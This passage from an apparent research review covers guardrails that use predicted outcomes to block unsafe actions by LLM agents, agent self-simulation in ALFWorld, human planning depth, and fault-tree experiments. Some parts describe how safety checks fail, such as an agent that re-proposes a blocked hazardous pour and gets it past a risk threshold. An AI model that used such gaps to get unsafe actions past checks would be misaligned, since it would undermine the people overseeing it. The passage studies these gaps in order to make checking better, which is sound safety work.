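| Feedback | Qwen3.5-27B | GLM-5.3-Flash | Gemini-3.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 76.8, 83.6 | 64.4, 85.7 | 69.5, 88.1 |
| Normal prediction | 85.1, 82.4 | 74.5, 77.3 | 72.2, 88.2 |
| Reversed prediction | 90.1, 13.7 | 87.4, 19.8 | 100.0, 4.7 |
| Sandbox test | 84.7, 78.3 | 73.8, 78.6 | 82.4, 89.7 |

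Reversing the predictions produced the highest adherence of the four, but the agents completed almost nothing. If most actions are safe, a reversed check blocks most of them, so the agent breaks few rules because it can do very little. A safety score is therefore hard to interpret without the completion score.

Replacing the explanation with unrelated text, while keeping the yes-or-no judgment of risk, raised Qwen3.5-27B's adherence score from 85.1 to 88.6 and lowered its completion score from 82.4 to 71.9. The paper cites this as evidence that safety gains don't depend on the agent using the prediction properly, but the system could still block risky actions because it kept the judgment. The drop in completion suggests that the normal explanation helped the agent find an acceptable way to finish. With Gemini, removing, damaging or replacing the explanation lowered both scores.

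The sandbox results also vary more than the paper's summary suggests. For Qwen3.5-27B and GLM-5.3-Flash, testing the action was no safer than predicting its outcome. For Gemini, testing raised adherence by 10.2 points and completion by 1.5. Some violations remained in every case. A sandbox test covers one action and only the rules the researchers could check, so it can miss harm that builds up later. The remaining violations do not by themselves show that the agents ignored correct information.

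One household run shows how a correct warning can fail to prevent harm. An agent was about to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The system blocked the action and advised switching off the strip. The agent tried, but the simulation did not allow it. The agent then again proposed pouring the water. The world model's output stated that the strip was still on but rated the risk at 0.45, below the limit of 0.7, so the system allowed the action. The run failed both the safety check and the task.

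Blocking actions can also do more harm than good when the predictions are accurate. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) gives a rule for deciding when to intervene. Suppose a share *p* of runs would fail without help. Intervening rescues a share *r* of those runs but spoils a share *d* of the others. It helps overall only if *pr* is greater than (1 − *p*)*d*, or

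*p* > *d*/(*r* + *d*).

If intervening rescues 30% of failing runs and spoils 10% of successful ones, it raises the overall success rate only when more than a quarter of runs would otherwise fail. In the paper's experiments, a model that predicted failures well (0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) lowered one agent's success rate by 26 percentage points and hardly affected another's.

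### Placebo notes for a single choice

Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, examine what an agent gains from imagining the outcomes of its own actions. They tested the agent on 1,590 decisions from 267 games of ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent has to find household objects and move, clean, heat or cool them. At each decision, the agent chose from four actions, one of which was impossible at that point. A planner with access to every object's location determined the best action. Choosing at random would be right about 26% of the time.

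A language model rated each action from 1 to 9, and the agent chose the one with the highest rating. The researchers changed only the short note that the model read beside each action. Some notes were placebos, with the form of a prediction but not its information. The table shows the accuracy without notes and how many percentage points each kind of note added or removed:

| Note | Llama-8B | Qwen-27B | Gemma-31B |
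|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 67.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| Generic text of the same length | −1.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Purpose of the action | +1.9 | +1.0 | +1.8 |
| The model's own simulation | −1.2 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Own simulations, swapped between actions | −5.2 | −7.1 | −8.2 |
| True result, with success and failure reversed | −9.7 | −7.5 | −9.8 |
| True result, without newly seen objects | +7.2 | +2.6 | +2.5 |
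| Full true result | +11.0 | +8.4 | +8.1 |

Misleading notes lowered accuracy, so the models were using what they read. True results helped them choose, but their own simulations made almost no difference.

One decision by Llama-8B shows how a simulation can mislead an agent. The agent was standing at a garbage can and had just seen the CD it needed. Without notes on what each action would do, it rated taking the CD highest, at 7.34, and going to the garbage can at 6.82. It then simulated going to the garbage can and described arriving and finding the CD, which raised the rating of this useless move to 7.47. In fact, the move did nothing, and a note with this true result lowered the rating to 5.04.

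Llama-8B simulated 86% of the impossible actions as if they worked. The larger models did this for only 25% and 27%, but their correct warnings were mostly about actions they had already rated lowest, so the simulations gave them little new information.

Simulations from another model improved accuracy when that model had more knowledge. Qwen-27B's simulations raised Llama-8B's accuracy by 5.0 points, while Llama-8B's simulations lowered the accuracy of the two larger models by 3.3 and 2.5 points. A checker with more knowledge might also help a weaker agent, but the guardrail study found no such benefit for Qwen3.5-27B. Constraint raised its safety adherence more when Qwen3.5-27B served as its own world model than when Gemini-3.7-Flash or DeepSeek-V4-Flash did.

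The gain of 8 to 11 points from true results overstates what better predictions could achieve. Those results revealed what was inside closed cupboards or in places the agent had not visited, which no world model could predict with certainty. Without that information, the gain for the two larger models was only about 2.5 points.

### Simulations as reminders over a whole game

Simulation was more useful over whole games. The agents played 134 new games of up to 40 steps each, proposing up to four actions at each step and rating them with or without notes:

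| Note | Qwen-27B: games won | Gemma-31B: games won |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.3% | 70.9% |
| Purpose of the action | 86.6% | 73.9% |
| Reminder of earlier observations | 87.3% | 72.4% |
| The model's own simulation | 90.3% | 76.9% |
| True result | 88.8% | 77.6% |

Qwen-27B won 12 more games with its own simulations than without notes. A reminder of what the agent had last seen at the place it was considering contained no prediction, but it still led to 8 more wins, two thirds of that gain. For Gemma-31B, the reminder's smaller effect could be due to chance. Gemma-31B won 77.6% of games when it took its first choice of action without rating alternatives, so simulation only made up for what it had lost by rating them.

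The imagined details were often wrong. When Qwen-27B went to a new place because its simulation put the object there, the object was there only 32% of the time. That was still twice the usual rate for a first visit, so the simulations contained useful guesses about where people keep things. They also reminded the agent of places it had already searched. In one game, it had to find a watch. Without notes, it searched the same twelve shelves twice and failed. With simulations, it tried more likely places and finished in 16 steps, although it had not predicted that the watch would be in the drawer where it found it.

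Chen and Chen attribute the difference between single choices and whole games to the length of the history. The single choices came early, typically at the third step, when there was little to remember. Later in a game, a note gathers the relevant facts for the agent when it has to choose. When the researchers swapped the notes between actions, Qwen-27B won only 76.1% of games, so each note had to match its action.

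An agent might read the nightly script's settings early in a task and, forty steps later, delete the directory without recalling that the script uses it. Asking the agent to write down the effects of the deletion could remind it of this, even if it is poor at predicting anything new. A reminder of which programs use the directory might work nearly as well. If so, a test of search order should include a group of agents that receive only reminders, since any list of consequences could help in this way regardless of its order.

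However, the ALFWorld experiments looked one step ahead and measured task success, not harm. An impossible action used up a step but did no damage. The model also rated actions by how well they would help finish the task, so it could accurately predict that the deletion would remove the directory and free disk space, and still rate the deletion highly.

The guardrail study did measure harm, but the sandbox showed agents only the result of the next action. Neither study gave an agent a correct account of what would happen several steps later. The models that played four-in-a-row made little use of the later moves they wrote down themselves, but agents might pay more attention to distant consequences if a reliable outside source predicted them.

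## How far and how widely people plan

People can imagine only a small fraction of the sequences of events that might follow their actions. They can consider many short sequences or a few long ones, and a mathematical model suggests that long ones are usually better for finding a good plan. In experiments, people look further ahead when a problem requires it, but they tend to stop considering a sequence once it leads to a large loss.

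### The case for depth

*Deep imagination is a close to optimal policy for planning* (Mastrogiuseppe and Moreno-Bote, 2022) models a planner whose tree of possible actions has unlimited depth and unlimited options at every point. In the paper's example, a traveler planning a vacation picks a country, then a city, then a restaurant. The planner has a fixed number of samples, each of which shows whether one item in the tree is good or bad. Each item has probability *p* of being good. A good item adds 1 to the value of its path and a bad item subtracts *p*/(1 − *p*), so an item's average value is zero. Unsampled items also count as zero. The planner allocates all its samples before seeing any results, then takes the path with the highest total.

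Suppose *p* is 0.5, so a good item adds 1 and a bad one subtracts 1, and the planner has six samples. The model's formulas give these averages:

| Use of the six samples | Average total of the best path |
|---|---|
| Six first actions | 0.97 |
| Two first actions and two follow-ups to each | 1.19 |
| Two chains of three actions | 0.94 |
| One chain of six actions | 0 |

A single chain of actions has an average total of zero because the planner has no alternatives to choose from. If the planner compares six first actions and looks only one step ahead, at least one is nearly always good, but the total can't exceed 1. With two options at each of two levels, the total is 2 in 61% of cases.

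Larger budgets favor longer paths. With 1,000 samples, taking two options at every point uses up the budget within nine levels, so the total can't exceed 9, while two chains of 500 actions average about 12.6. Mastrogiuseppe and Moreno-Bote found that the best approach in most settings was to sample about two first actions and soon stop branching. Always using two unbranched chains gave a total about 20% lower than the best choice in most settings.

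This advantage disappears if good items are rare and the planner has few samples. It is then better to spend them all on first actions, though the gain is small. Depth also matters less if later rewards count for less. When rewards were multiplied by a further factor *γ* at each level, sampling about two options at each point remained best for *γ* above 0.9, but breadth was better at much lower values.

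Unreliable predictions have a similar effect. Giving each link a 0.9 chance of being right, as in the earlier illustration, is roughly like using a *γ* of 0.9.

The model also assumes that the value of one item reveals nothing about any other. Mastrogiuseppe and Moreno-Bote expect depth to keep its advantage without this assumption. They also expect a planner who could see each result before choosing the next sample to search somewhat more broadly, but they tested neither prediction.

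None of this supports depth-first search. Without a depth limit, it would use the whole budget on one chain, which is the worst choice in the table. The planner also commits all its samples at once, so the results depend on which items it examines, not on their order.

### One good path or every hazard

Now suppose the six samples are used to find hazards, and every bad item is a hazard. Each of the four arrangements in the table finds three hazards on average, including the single chain that was worthless to the planner. Depth helps the planner because rewards add up along a path, but it doesn't make the items on that path more likely to be hazards.

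Skipping branches is also a bigger problem when searching for hazards than when searching for a good option. Suppose a traveler is considering ten countries, five of which would make a good trip. If the traveler looks into two at random, there is a 78% chance that at least one is good. The traveler can then ignore the other eight, because the trip will go to only one country.

Unlike alternatives, the effects of an action all happen, whether or not a checker has considered them. If deleting a directory has ten immediate effects and one of them leads to serious harm, a checker that follows two at random finds the harm only 20% of the time.

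As with the tree of 340 items, searching deeper would find more hazards only if hazards were more common further from the action, but in the model every level has the same share of bad items.

### Many options or more information about a few

Depth can also mean learning more about one option instead of looking further ahead. *Balance between breadth and depth in human many-alternative decisions* (Vidal, Soto-Faraco and colleagues, 2022) studied this with a game about buying apricots. Players received between 2 and 32 coins and could spend each one on a single apricot from any of 10 or 32 suppliers. They found out which apricots were good only after spending every coin. They then bought 100 apricots from one of the suppliers they had tried.

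The researchers ran four versions, with 18 or 45 participants each. People with two or three coins tried a different supplier with almost every coin. With the largest budgets, they tried only about 40% as many suppliers as they had coins and used the rest to sample the same suppliers again. The number of suppliers grew roughly in proportion to

*C*^*a*,

where *C* is the number of coins and *a* is close to 3/4. Doubling the coins therefore raised the number of suppliers by about 68%.

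The best value of *a* depends on how common good apricots are:

| Average share of good apricots | Best value of *a* | Players' average |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.877 | 0.795 |
| 50% | 0.732 | 0.705 |
| 75% | 0.612 | 0.688 |

Players adjusted in the right direction, but not far enough. They tried too few suppliers when good apricots were rare and too many when good ones were common. The gap in the middle row could be due to chance. These mistakes had little effect on how many good apricots they bought, and in the other two settings their choices improved with practice.

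The preference for breadth on a small budget is consistent with the vacation model, because a second apricot from the same supplier only improves an estimate, whereas a further step along a path can add a reward.

A system that checks an agent's plans can similarly ask a language model about many effects once each, or ask about the same effect several times to see whether the answers agree. The apricot results suggest covering many effects first and repeating questions only when the system can make more queries. But the players needed only one good supplier, and someone who had to identify every bad one would need to try them all.

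### Adjusting how far to look

In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025) tested whether people look further ahead when a problem requires it. Players had 60 seconds to collect every gem on a grid by tracing a path that visited no point twice. They could undo moves, but this took time. The researchers recruited 160 people online and analyzed the 65 who tried at least 80 of the 90 puzzles.

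The puzzles required different amounts of planning. Players could solve the easiest ones by always going to the nearest gem. In others, this led to a dead end, and players had to plan a route through as many as eight gems before moving. The researchers wrote eight versions of a planning program, which looked one to eight gems ahead, and ran each version 500 times on every puzzle. They then compared the number of gems the programs collected with the number people collected before first undoing a move.

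For each group of puzzles, the program that looked just far enough ahead to solve them was most often the best match for people. A program that adjusted its depth in this way matched people better than any program with a fixed depth. But when the researchers added random moves to improve the programs' fit, a program with a fixed depth of eight matched people about as well as the adjustable one. People's moves seemed more random on puzzles that required more planning.

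The study doesn't show how people knew how far ahead to look. They may have judged it from the layout, or started with a short plan and extended it until it worked, as in iterative deepening. The second method works well when a short plan visibly fails, for example because it leaves a gem out of reach. If the failure is latent, such as a faulty sales report some time after a deletion, the planner has no sign that the plan needs extending.

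Players also preferred points with many connections, even when these were not on the shortest route. Eluchans and colleagues suggest that this kept more options open. An agent with the same habit might move files to another disk instead of deleting them, which could limit the damage from hazards nobody predicted.

People sometimes come close to a full search of the next few steps. In *Prospective Optimization with Limited Resources* (Snider, Lee and colleagues, 2015), participants moved up a scrolling screen one row at a time, each time choosing one of two disks to touch. Larger disks were worth more. The researchers compared people's scores and choices with those of programs that looked different distances ahead.

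People seemed to look about three to five rows ahead, depending on the method and the scrolling speed. Their behavior fitted a search of every path within that distance that counted even small rewards, but not a strategy of seeking only the largest disks or avoiding the smallest. Judging by its statistical tests, the study apparently had only six participants, all of whom had trained on the task.

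At the slower speed, people's scores matched both those of a program that looked four rows ahead and made a new plan at every step, and those of a program that looked five rows ahead but made a new plan only every three or four steps. An agent with a fixed amount of computing power faces the same trade-off between looking further ahead and replanning more often. It can trace the effects of its whole plan once in detail, or check less far ahead but do so again before each action. The second approach is more useful if files or other programs may change while the agent is working.

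### Stopping at a loss

People search less thoroughly when a path leads through a large loss. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) had 46 people move between six boxes on a screen by pressing one of two buttons. Participants won or lost a fixed amount of money with each move. They first practiced until they knew where each button led, then planned sequences of two to eight moves to earn as much as they could.

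Most moves won or lost 20 pence, and the best won 140. The worst lost 70, 100 or 140 pence, depending on the group. The group facing losses of 140 always had an equally good sequence that avoided them. The other two groups sometimes had to accept a large loss to reach a larger reward.

The researchers inferred where people stopped thinking from the moves they chose. In their model, the value of a move is

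*r* + (1 − *s*)*V*,

where *r* is the immediate gain or loss, *V* is the value of the best continuation and *s* is the probability of stopping the search after that move. Suppose a move loses 70 and leads to one that wins 140. A full search gives the pair a value of 70. If the probability of stopping is 0.6, the value falls to −14 and the move looks bad.

The model fit the data better when it had one probability of stopping after a large loss and another for all other moves. The estimated probability of stopping was higher after large losses for 40 of the 46 participants. A model in which people searched every sequence to the end predicted 77% of choices. The best model predicted 91%, though it also allowed people to favor boxes that had paid well before.

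A strong dislike of losses could produce similar choices, because ignoring a reward of 140 that follows a loss of 100 has the same effect as counting the loss as 240. Huys and colleagues therefore included extra weight for losses in their models. People seemed to weigh losses about 1.4 times as heavily as equal gains, but the models still fitted better when they also included a tendency to stop searching ahead after large losses.

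People stopped in this way even when it cost them money. The habit did not differ clearly between the groups, although it was harmless in one and expensive in the others, which is why Huys and colleagues call it a reflex. It had more effect in longer problems. People in the group with losses of 70 accepted the loss when it came first in a three-move problem and a larger reward came after it. When the same three moves came at the end of a five-move problem, they tended to avoid the loss and miss the reward.

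In a search for hazards, the early loss may lead to a worse one. Suppose that deleting the old directory makes the nightly script fail, a loss of 70, and that the failure later leads to a bad order, a loss of 200. Moving the files instead takes extra work, a loss of 100, and has no later effects. Someone who stops searching at each large loss compares 70 with 100 and chooses deletion, but the full losses are 270 and 100.

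This example goes beyond the evidence, because the experiment tested rewards behind losses, not larger losses behind smaller ones. Stopping at a loss is also harmless if the searcher rejects any action that leads to a serious loss. It becomes dangerous when the searcher accepts the early loss, or compares it with the loss from another action, without looking further. A searcher that strictly follows either breadth-first or depth-first search avoids this problem, since neither method ends a branch just because it contains a hazard.

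People in the disk experiment didn't ignore paths with small rewards, which seems to conflict with this result. But even a small disk was worth something, while the worst moves between the boxes lost a lot of money. The two studies are consistent if a large loss interrupts the search but a small gain doesn't.

People can also miss a loss because they are focused on their own plans. In *Adaptive search space pruning in complex strategic problems*, participants looked for winning moves near the end of games won by placing several pieces in a row. The researchers recorded the moves they tried on a practice board. Participants focused on winning sequences made possible by the last move they had tried, so they tended to overlook the opponent's winning moves. This shortcut still outperformed the other strategies tested for these positions.

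A person or agent tracing how a deletion frees disk space could similarly overlook its effect on someone else's work. That would make the shortcut less useful, because the aim is to find effects unrelated to the goal.

### First-time players and experts

Collins and colleagues studied how people play games they have never seen before, in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025). In one of their experiments, 302 people played 40 unfamiliar board games and tic-tac-toe, with no one playing the same game twice. The researchers compared 9,892 moves with the predictions of three models:

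- The random model treats all legal moves alike.
- The flat model scores a move by how much it helps the player and blocks the opponent, without considering the next reply.
- The expert model searches about five moves ahead.

The flat model fitted best of the three, both overall and for 37 of the 41 games. It typically gave the move a person chose about 1.7 times the probability that the expert model did, and about twice the probability that the random model did. It did less well on tic-tac-toe, which most people know, and on games in which completing a line loses.

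Flat planning can still reach distant outcomes. Collins and colleagues also asked 246 people who had not yet played the games how much fun each would be. The flat model simulated games from start to finish, with both players choosing every move without looking ahead. The balance, length and reward for thinking in these simulated games explained 57% of the variation in the ratings. No model could have explained more than about 60%, because people disagreed with each other.

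These simulations are single-chain searches, repeated a few times. If people think about side effects the same way, they could miss a rare harm, even an early one, just as a program that runs only a few simulations can.

Practice seems to make people plan further ahead. Van Opheusden and colleagues found that planning depth increased with expertise among players of the four-in-a-row game that the language models later played. Wei Ji Ma, one of the researchers, said that "even a relatively modest amount of practice" can improve depth (Medical Xpress, 2023).

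Estimates for chess experts vary more. Eluchans and colleagues cite classic studies in which top players looked 3.6 to 5.4 moves ahead on average, and another study in which grandmasters averaged 13.8.

The findings about novices and experts are compatible because they describe different stages of learning. The expert model that fitted first-time players poorly takes its search size from van Opheusden's players after hours of practice. A novice may gain little from looking five moves ahead without knowing which of the resulting positions are good. Practice improves that judgment, which makes a deeper search more worthwhile. This explanation is plausible, but Collins and colleagues could not test it because their players switched games after one round.

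The comparison between the flat and expert models also doesn't isolate the effect of search depth. According to *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, the expert model searches deeper and also scores positions with a more sophisticated formula, which could account for part of its poor fit.

Inexperienced people sometimes plan far ahead. The gem collectors never saw the same grid twice, yet many seemed to plan several gems ahead. They had no opponent to predict and could see the whole grid. Late in the board games, when fewer moves remained, deeper models fitted people about as well as the flat model. A newcomer to a computer system may also be able to trace a long chain of effects if each link is visible, for example in a list of which programs read which files.

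An expert's deeper search is still selective. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* describes the model behind the four-in-a-row estimates. The model uses best-first search, repeatedly extending the line of play that currently looks best for both players and dropping moves with low scores. It also ignores some board features at random to imitate lapses of attention. With more practice, a player can therefore search further along promising lines without searching every branch.

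Players also find out quickly when they have overlooked something, because they lose the game. People who approve an agent's plans get less of this feedback. A user who allows the deletion may never learn that it caused the faulty sales report, and would then have no reason to look further next time.

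## Fault trees: finishing each level and noticing missing branches

One of safety engineers' main tools is the fault tree, a diagram that begins with a failure and works back to its causes. The rules for drawing one require analysts to work level by level rather than follow branches by instinct. Psychologists have also used fault trees to test whether people notice when whole branches are missing.

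### From a failure back to its causes

The failure at the top of a fault tree is called the *top event*. Its immediate causes go on the level below, and a gate shows how they combine. An OR gate means any one cause is enough to produce the failure, while an AND gate means all of them have to occur. The analyst then breaks down each cause in the same way, stopping at events that need no further explanation, such as a valve sticking.

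For the disk-space task, the top event could be that the user loses last year's invoices for good. This requires three things, which go under an AND gate: the agent deletes the directory, the version history is gone, and no other copy exists. The third has an OR gate below it, because the user may never have made a backup or the backup may have failed.

The AND gate in a fault tree shows how hazards combine, whereas an effect tree puts the loss of the invoices and the loss of their history on separate branches. But as in any backward search, someone has to name the harm first, so a fault tree for the lost invoices would never lead to the sales report that omits a region.

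### The failure between D and E

The *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), the classic manual published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives the example of a system of units that pass on a signal. Unit A sends the signal to B and C, which each send it to D, and D sends it to E. D needs the signal from only one of B and C, so each is a backup for the other. The units could be amplifiers, valves or people in a chain of command, and the example assumes that the connections never fail.

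The top event is that E gets no signal. An analyst who takes one causal step at a time would reason like this:

1. E gets no signal because D gives no output.
2. D gives no output because D itself has failed or because no signal reaches D.
3. No signal reaches D because B gives no output and C gives no output.
4. B gives no output because B has failed or because no signal reaches B. The same goes for C.
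5. No signal reaches B or C because A gives no output, which means that A has failed or that no signal reaches A.

E may get no signal because D receives no input, or because D receives the signal and fails to pass it on. A hurried analyst might go straight from "no signal to E" to "no input to D" and miss the second cause. D's own failure would then be missing from the tree, even if the rest of the tree were perfect.

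Suppose each of the four units independently has a 1% chance of failing, and A always receives its signal. E then gets no signal if A fails, if D fails, or if B and C both fail. The probability of this is about 2%. If the tree omits D's failure, it gives about 1%.

The same mistake is easy to make when searching forward. An agent might go from "delete the directory" to "the sales report omits a region" without writing down that the nightly script fails in between. It would then miss the other effects of that failure, such as customers not receiving invoices the script normally sends.

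### One step at a time and one level at a time

Vesely and colleagues use the example to explain the *immediate cause* concept, which they also call the "Think Small" rule. The analyst must look for the immediate causes of each event instead of its root causes, one step at a time. A separate rule, *Complete-the-Gate*, requires the analyst to define all the inputs to a gate before analyzing any of them further.

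These rules guard against different mistakes. An analyst could work strictly level by level and still miss D's failure by writing "no input to D" as the only cause on the first level. Another could work depth-first in small steps and find it, for example by starting with "no input to D", tracing the signal all the way back to A, and then going back to check whether D itself had failed. The example therefore supports small steps more directly than it supports breadth-first search.

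Completing the gate still helps in practice, because an analyst who has written down both causes of "no output from D" is less likely to forget the second. A depth-first analyst has to remember to come back to it, and may run out of time on the way to A. Vesely and colleagues illustrate this danger with an imaginary Professor Jones, an expert in one part of a problem, who follows one fascinating question to the next. When the decision is due, essential information is missing that Jones could have collected with the same effort.

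Taken literally, the rule allows depth-first search. An analyst could define every input to a gate, pick one, define all of its causes, and continue to the bottom before returning to the others. Vesely and colleagues rule this out when they explain that the tree should grow in levels and that the analyst should complete each level before considering a lower one.

The literal version is a useful compromise for an agent with a small budget. In the earlier tree of 340 items, a search that lists all the direct effects of an item before going deeper would spend its budget of 20 like this:

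| Level | Breadth-first | Depth-first | Depth-first, listing all direct effects at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 14 | 8 |

In the last column, the agent still follows only one immediate effect downward, but it at least lists the other three. A user who reads the list would see that the invoices are at risk, even if the agent spent most of its effort on the dead shortcut.

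Vesely and colleagues present the handbook's rules as lessons from practice. They write that fault trees developed over about 15 years, at first as an art, until it became clear that the successful trees all followed certain rules. They don't report how many unsuccessful trees followed the same rules, or compare analysts who used the rules with analysts who didn't.

NASA's version, *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), keeps both rules and repeats the example of units A to E almost word for word. It softens the claim slightly, describing successful trees as "best drawn" according to the rules. The rules lasted two decades, which suggests engineers found them useful. However, Vesely co-wrote both handbooks, so the second is not independent confirmation. The NASA handbook also adds no experiment on the order of work.

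### Shared causes further down

Stopping after the upper levels can also give a false sense of safety. Suppose the analyst of the signal system stops after writing that no signal reaches D if B and C both give no output. The analyst considers only failures of B and C themselves, each with a 1% chance, so the chance that both fail is 0.01% and the backup seems to work well. But two levels further down, the event "A gives no output" appears under both B and C. A has a 1% chance of failing, so it is a hundred times as likely to cut off D as separate failures of B and C.

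This happened on a large scale at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), a chapter on how people judge risks, cites it as an example of experts overlooking a path to disaster. The plant had five emergency systems for cooling the reactor core, but the electrical cables that controlled them ran too close together, so a single fire damaged all five. An analyst could have listed all five systems under an AND gate, completed that level, and concluded that a total loss of cooling was extremely unlikely.

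Stamatelatos and colleagues therefore advise analysts to go deep enough to find such dependencies, such as a shared power supply or source of cooling water. But they write that analysts have more often made trees too deep than too shallow. A valve has more than a hundred parts, and a tree that lists them all is hard to read and requires failure rates that nobody has measured.

So a fixed number of levels is a poor stopping rule for an agent. The user may have one copy of the invoices in the old directory and another in a backup folder. The invoices seem safe until the agent checks where the folders are and finds that both are on the disk it is about to clean up. After that, it has little reason to trace how the disk stores individual files.

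### Stopping at the first likely cause

Without such rules, people tend to pursue one cause and neglect the others. In *Strategies of information search in causal analysis* (Shaklee and Fischhoff, 1982), people had to explain everyday events that could have several causes at once. The researchers wanted to know which of these strategies people used:

- In *parallel search*, they collect information about all the possible causes before judging any of them.
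- In *serial search*, they settle the role of one cause, then go on to the next.
- In *truncated search*, they settle the role of one cause and stop.

Parallel search is close to completing a gate, serial search is more like depth-first search, and truncated search is like following a single chain. Any of the causes could have produced the event alone, as with the inputs to an OR gate, so finding one did not rule out the others.

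In one event, the police arrested Jim for speeding. He might have had a habit of driving fast, been late, or been framed. Some participants also learned that he owned a sports car, which points to the first cause. They then chose the one question whose answer would most help explain the arrest, such as what his speeding record was or when he was due to arrive.

Across 19 such events, participants who had received a fact pointing to one cause chose the question about that cause 78% of the time. Participants without the fact chose the same questions 44% of the time. In an earlier experiment, participants wrote their own questions and also favored the cause that already looked likely.

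Participants could ask only one question in these two experiments, so the results can't distinguish serial from truncated search. A fourth experiment gave evidence for truncated search, and in a fifth, people still preferred the likely cause when they could search for longer.

Shaklee and Fischhoff did not test whether a rule like Complete-the-Gate would change this behavior. Their participants were also explaining something that had already happened, for which one good cause can be enough, while someone looking for hazards needs to find all of them. But if analysts have the same habit, their trees will tend to have one detailed branch and several missing ones, so it matters whether anyone would notice the gaps.

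### A car that won't start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested this in a 1978 paper, *Fault Trees* (reprinted in 2012). They chose fault trees partly because a major US study of nuclear reactor safety had relied on them. Their own tree covered a more familiar problem, a car that fails to start.

The full tree had six main branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, the engine, and mischief. The branches listed more specific causes, such as headlights left on or a loose cable. A seventh branch, "all other problems", had nothing below it.

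The researchers asked college students to imagine 100 trips delayed by at least a minute because the car wouldn't start, and to estimate how many of the delays came from each branch. One group received the full tree. Two other groups received trees with three of the six main branches pruned. The researchers didn't tell these two groups about the pruning, but the instructions for every group mentioned that the main categories probably didn't cover all the possibilities.

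Problems that belonged to the missing branches should have gone under "all other problems". If students with the full tree attributed 39% of delays to the starting system, ignition and mischief, students who couldn't see those branches should have added about 39 percentage points to "other". The researchers later repeated the test with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average. Slovic and colleagues give these results:

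| Participants and missing branches | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the pruned tree | What "other" should have been |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students: battery, fuel system, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics: starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The figures in the last column come from the group that received the full tree, so the comparison is fair only if the groups would otherwise have given similar estimates. But ordinary differences between groups are unlikely to explain gaps this large.

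Students who saw the first pruned tree gave estimates almost as if the missing problems did not exist. Deleting the three branches from the full-tree estimates and scaling the rest up to 100% gives 43% for the battery, 32% for fuel, 12% for the engine and 13% for "other". The students' averages were 43%, 31%, 12% and 14%.

Slovic and colleagues seem a little harsh in describing the mechanics as almost as insensitive as the students. The mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "other", compared with 16% for students who had the same branches removed. The size of this difference is uncertain, though, because only 13 mechanics received the full tree and 16 the pruned one. Even the mechanics gave "other" less than half of what it should have had.

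In a second study with similar results, people who saw a pruned tree also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start overall. A user who receives an incomplete list of side effects may likewise conclude that the deletion is safer than it is, even if every item on the list is correct.

### Why the missing problems did not come to mind

People might underestimate "all other problems" for several reasons, and Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three of them:

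- *Availability*: people judge a problem to be common if examples come to mind easily, and problems that are not on the tree come to mind less easily.
- *Ambiguity*: some problems fit more than one branch. A driver might count a bad cable under the starting system if that branch is on the tree, and otherwise under the battery instead of "other".
- *Credibility*: people may assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important.

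To separate these explanations, the researchers varied how credible the story behind the tree was. They also asked people to come up with causes of the fault, which tested availability, and to sort causes into categories, which tested ambiguity.

Availability was a broad source of error. Ambiguity added to the error where the tree's designer could not remove the overlap between categories. Credibility explained none of the underestimation, although people had clear expectations of what a credible tree should contain.

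Given the result for ambiguity, the 1978 figures may partly reflect students sorting problems differently rather than forgetting them. For example, a student may have counted a starting problem under "battery". This explanation is weaker for the nightly script, since a user is unlikely to count its failure under "missing invoices".

If availability is the main cause, a note that the list may be incomplete will probably not help much. The students had such a note, along with an empty branch for everything else, and still gave that branch too little weight. A checklist should work better because it names the missing categories. Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend one for fault trees to remind analysts that a part can fail under normal conditions, fail under conditions it was not built for, or work properly at the wrong time. They write that many trees have left out one of these because of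 "shortcut thinking".

*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found that people who knew more about a subject were more accurate and less biased by a pruned tree, but still didn't adjust fully for what was missing. This fits the mechanics' results. A system administrator might therefore judge an agent's list better than the user who asked for more disk space, but still not reliably.

### What a reviewer would notice

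The car experiment gave participants finished diagrams and varied which branches they included, so it did not test the effect of search order. But the main branches that the researchers removed are like the immediate effects that a depth-first search misses when its budget runs out. The experiment also did not test whether people notice when every branch is present but ends too soon, as happens when a breadth-first search is interrupted.

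It is also unclear how well the results apply to someone whose job is to find gaps. In *NYTimes*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, the engineer Matthew Squair (2014) argued that the results apply to experts who review safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Another engineer, Patrick Graydon, objected that the study participants had used the trees as an aid to a different task and that nobody had asked them to be skeptical critics.

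The instructions support Graydon's objection, since participants were told that the tree was meant to help them think about the problem and were asked only for estimates. A reviewer looking for missing branches might do better. But people who approve an agent's plan may be more like the students, because they mainly want to know whether to go ahead.

Squair also cited a 2006 review that found omitted evidence in all three published safety cases it examined. One, for European airspace, had not considered how different geographical areas might affect each other. He presumed that regulators had approved these documents. If so, trained reviewers do miss such gaps, but three cases are too few to show how often.

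One of his suggestions was a separate team to find weaknesses in the system. For an agent, this could be a second checker that lists the effects itself before seeing the agent's list. Because the checker would not start from the agent's branches, it would be less likely to leave out the invoices or the nightly script just because the agent did.

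## Experiments comparing methods of hazard analysis

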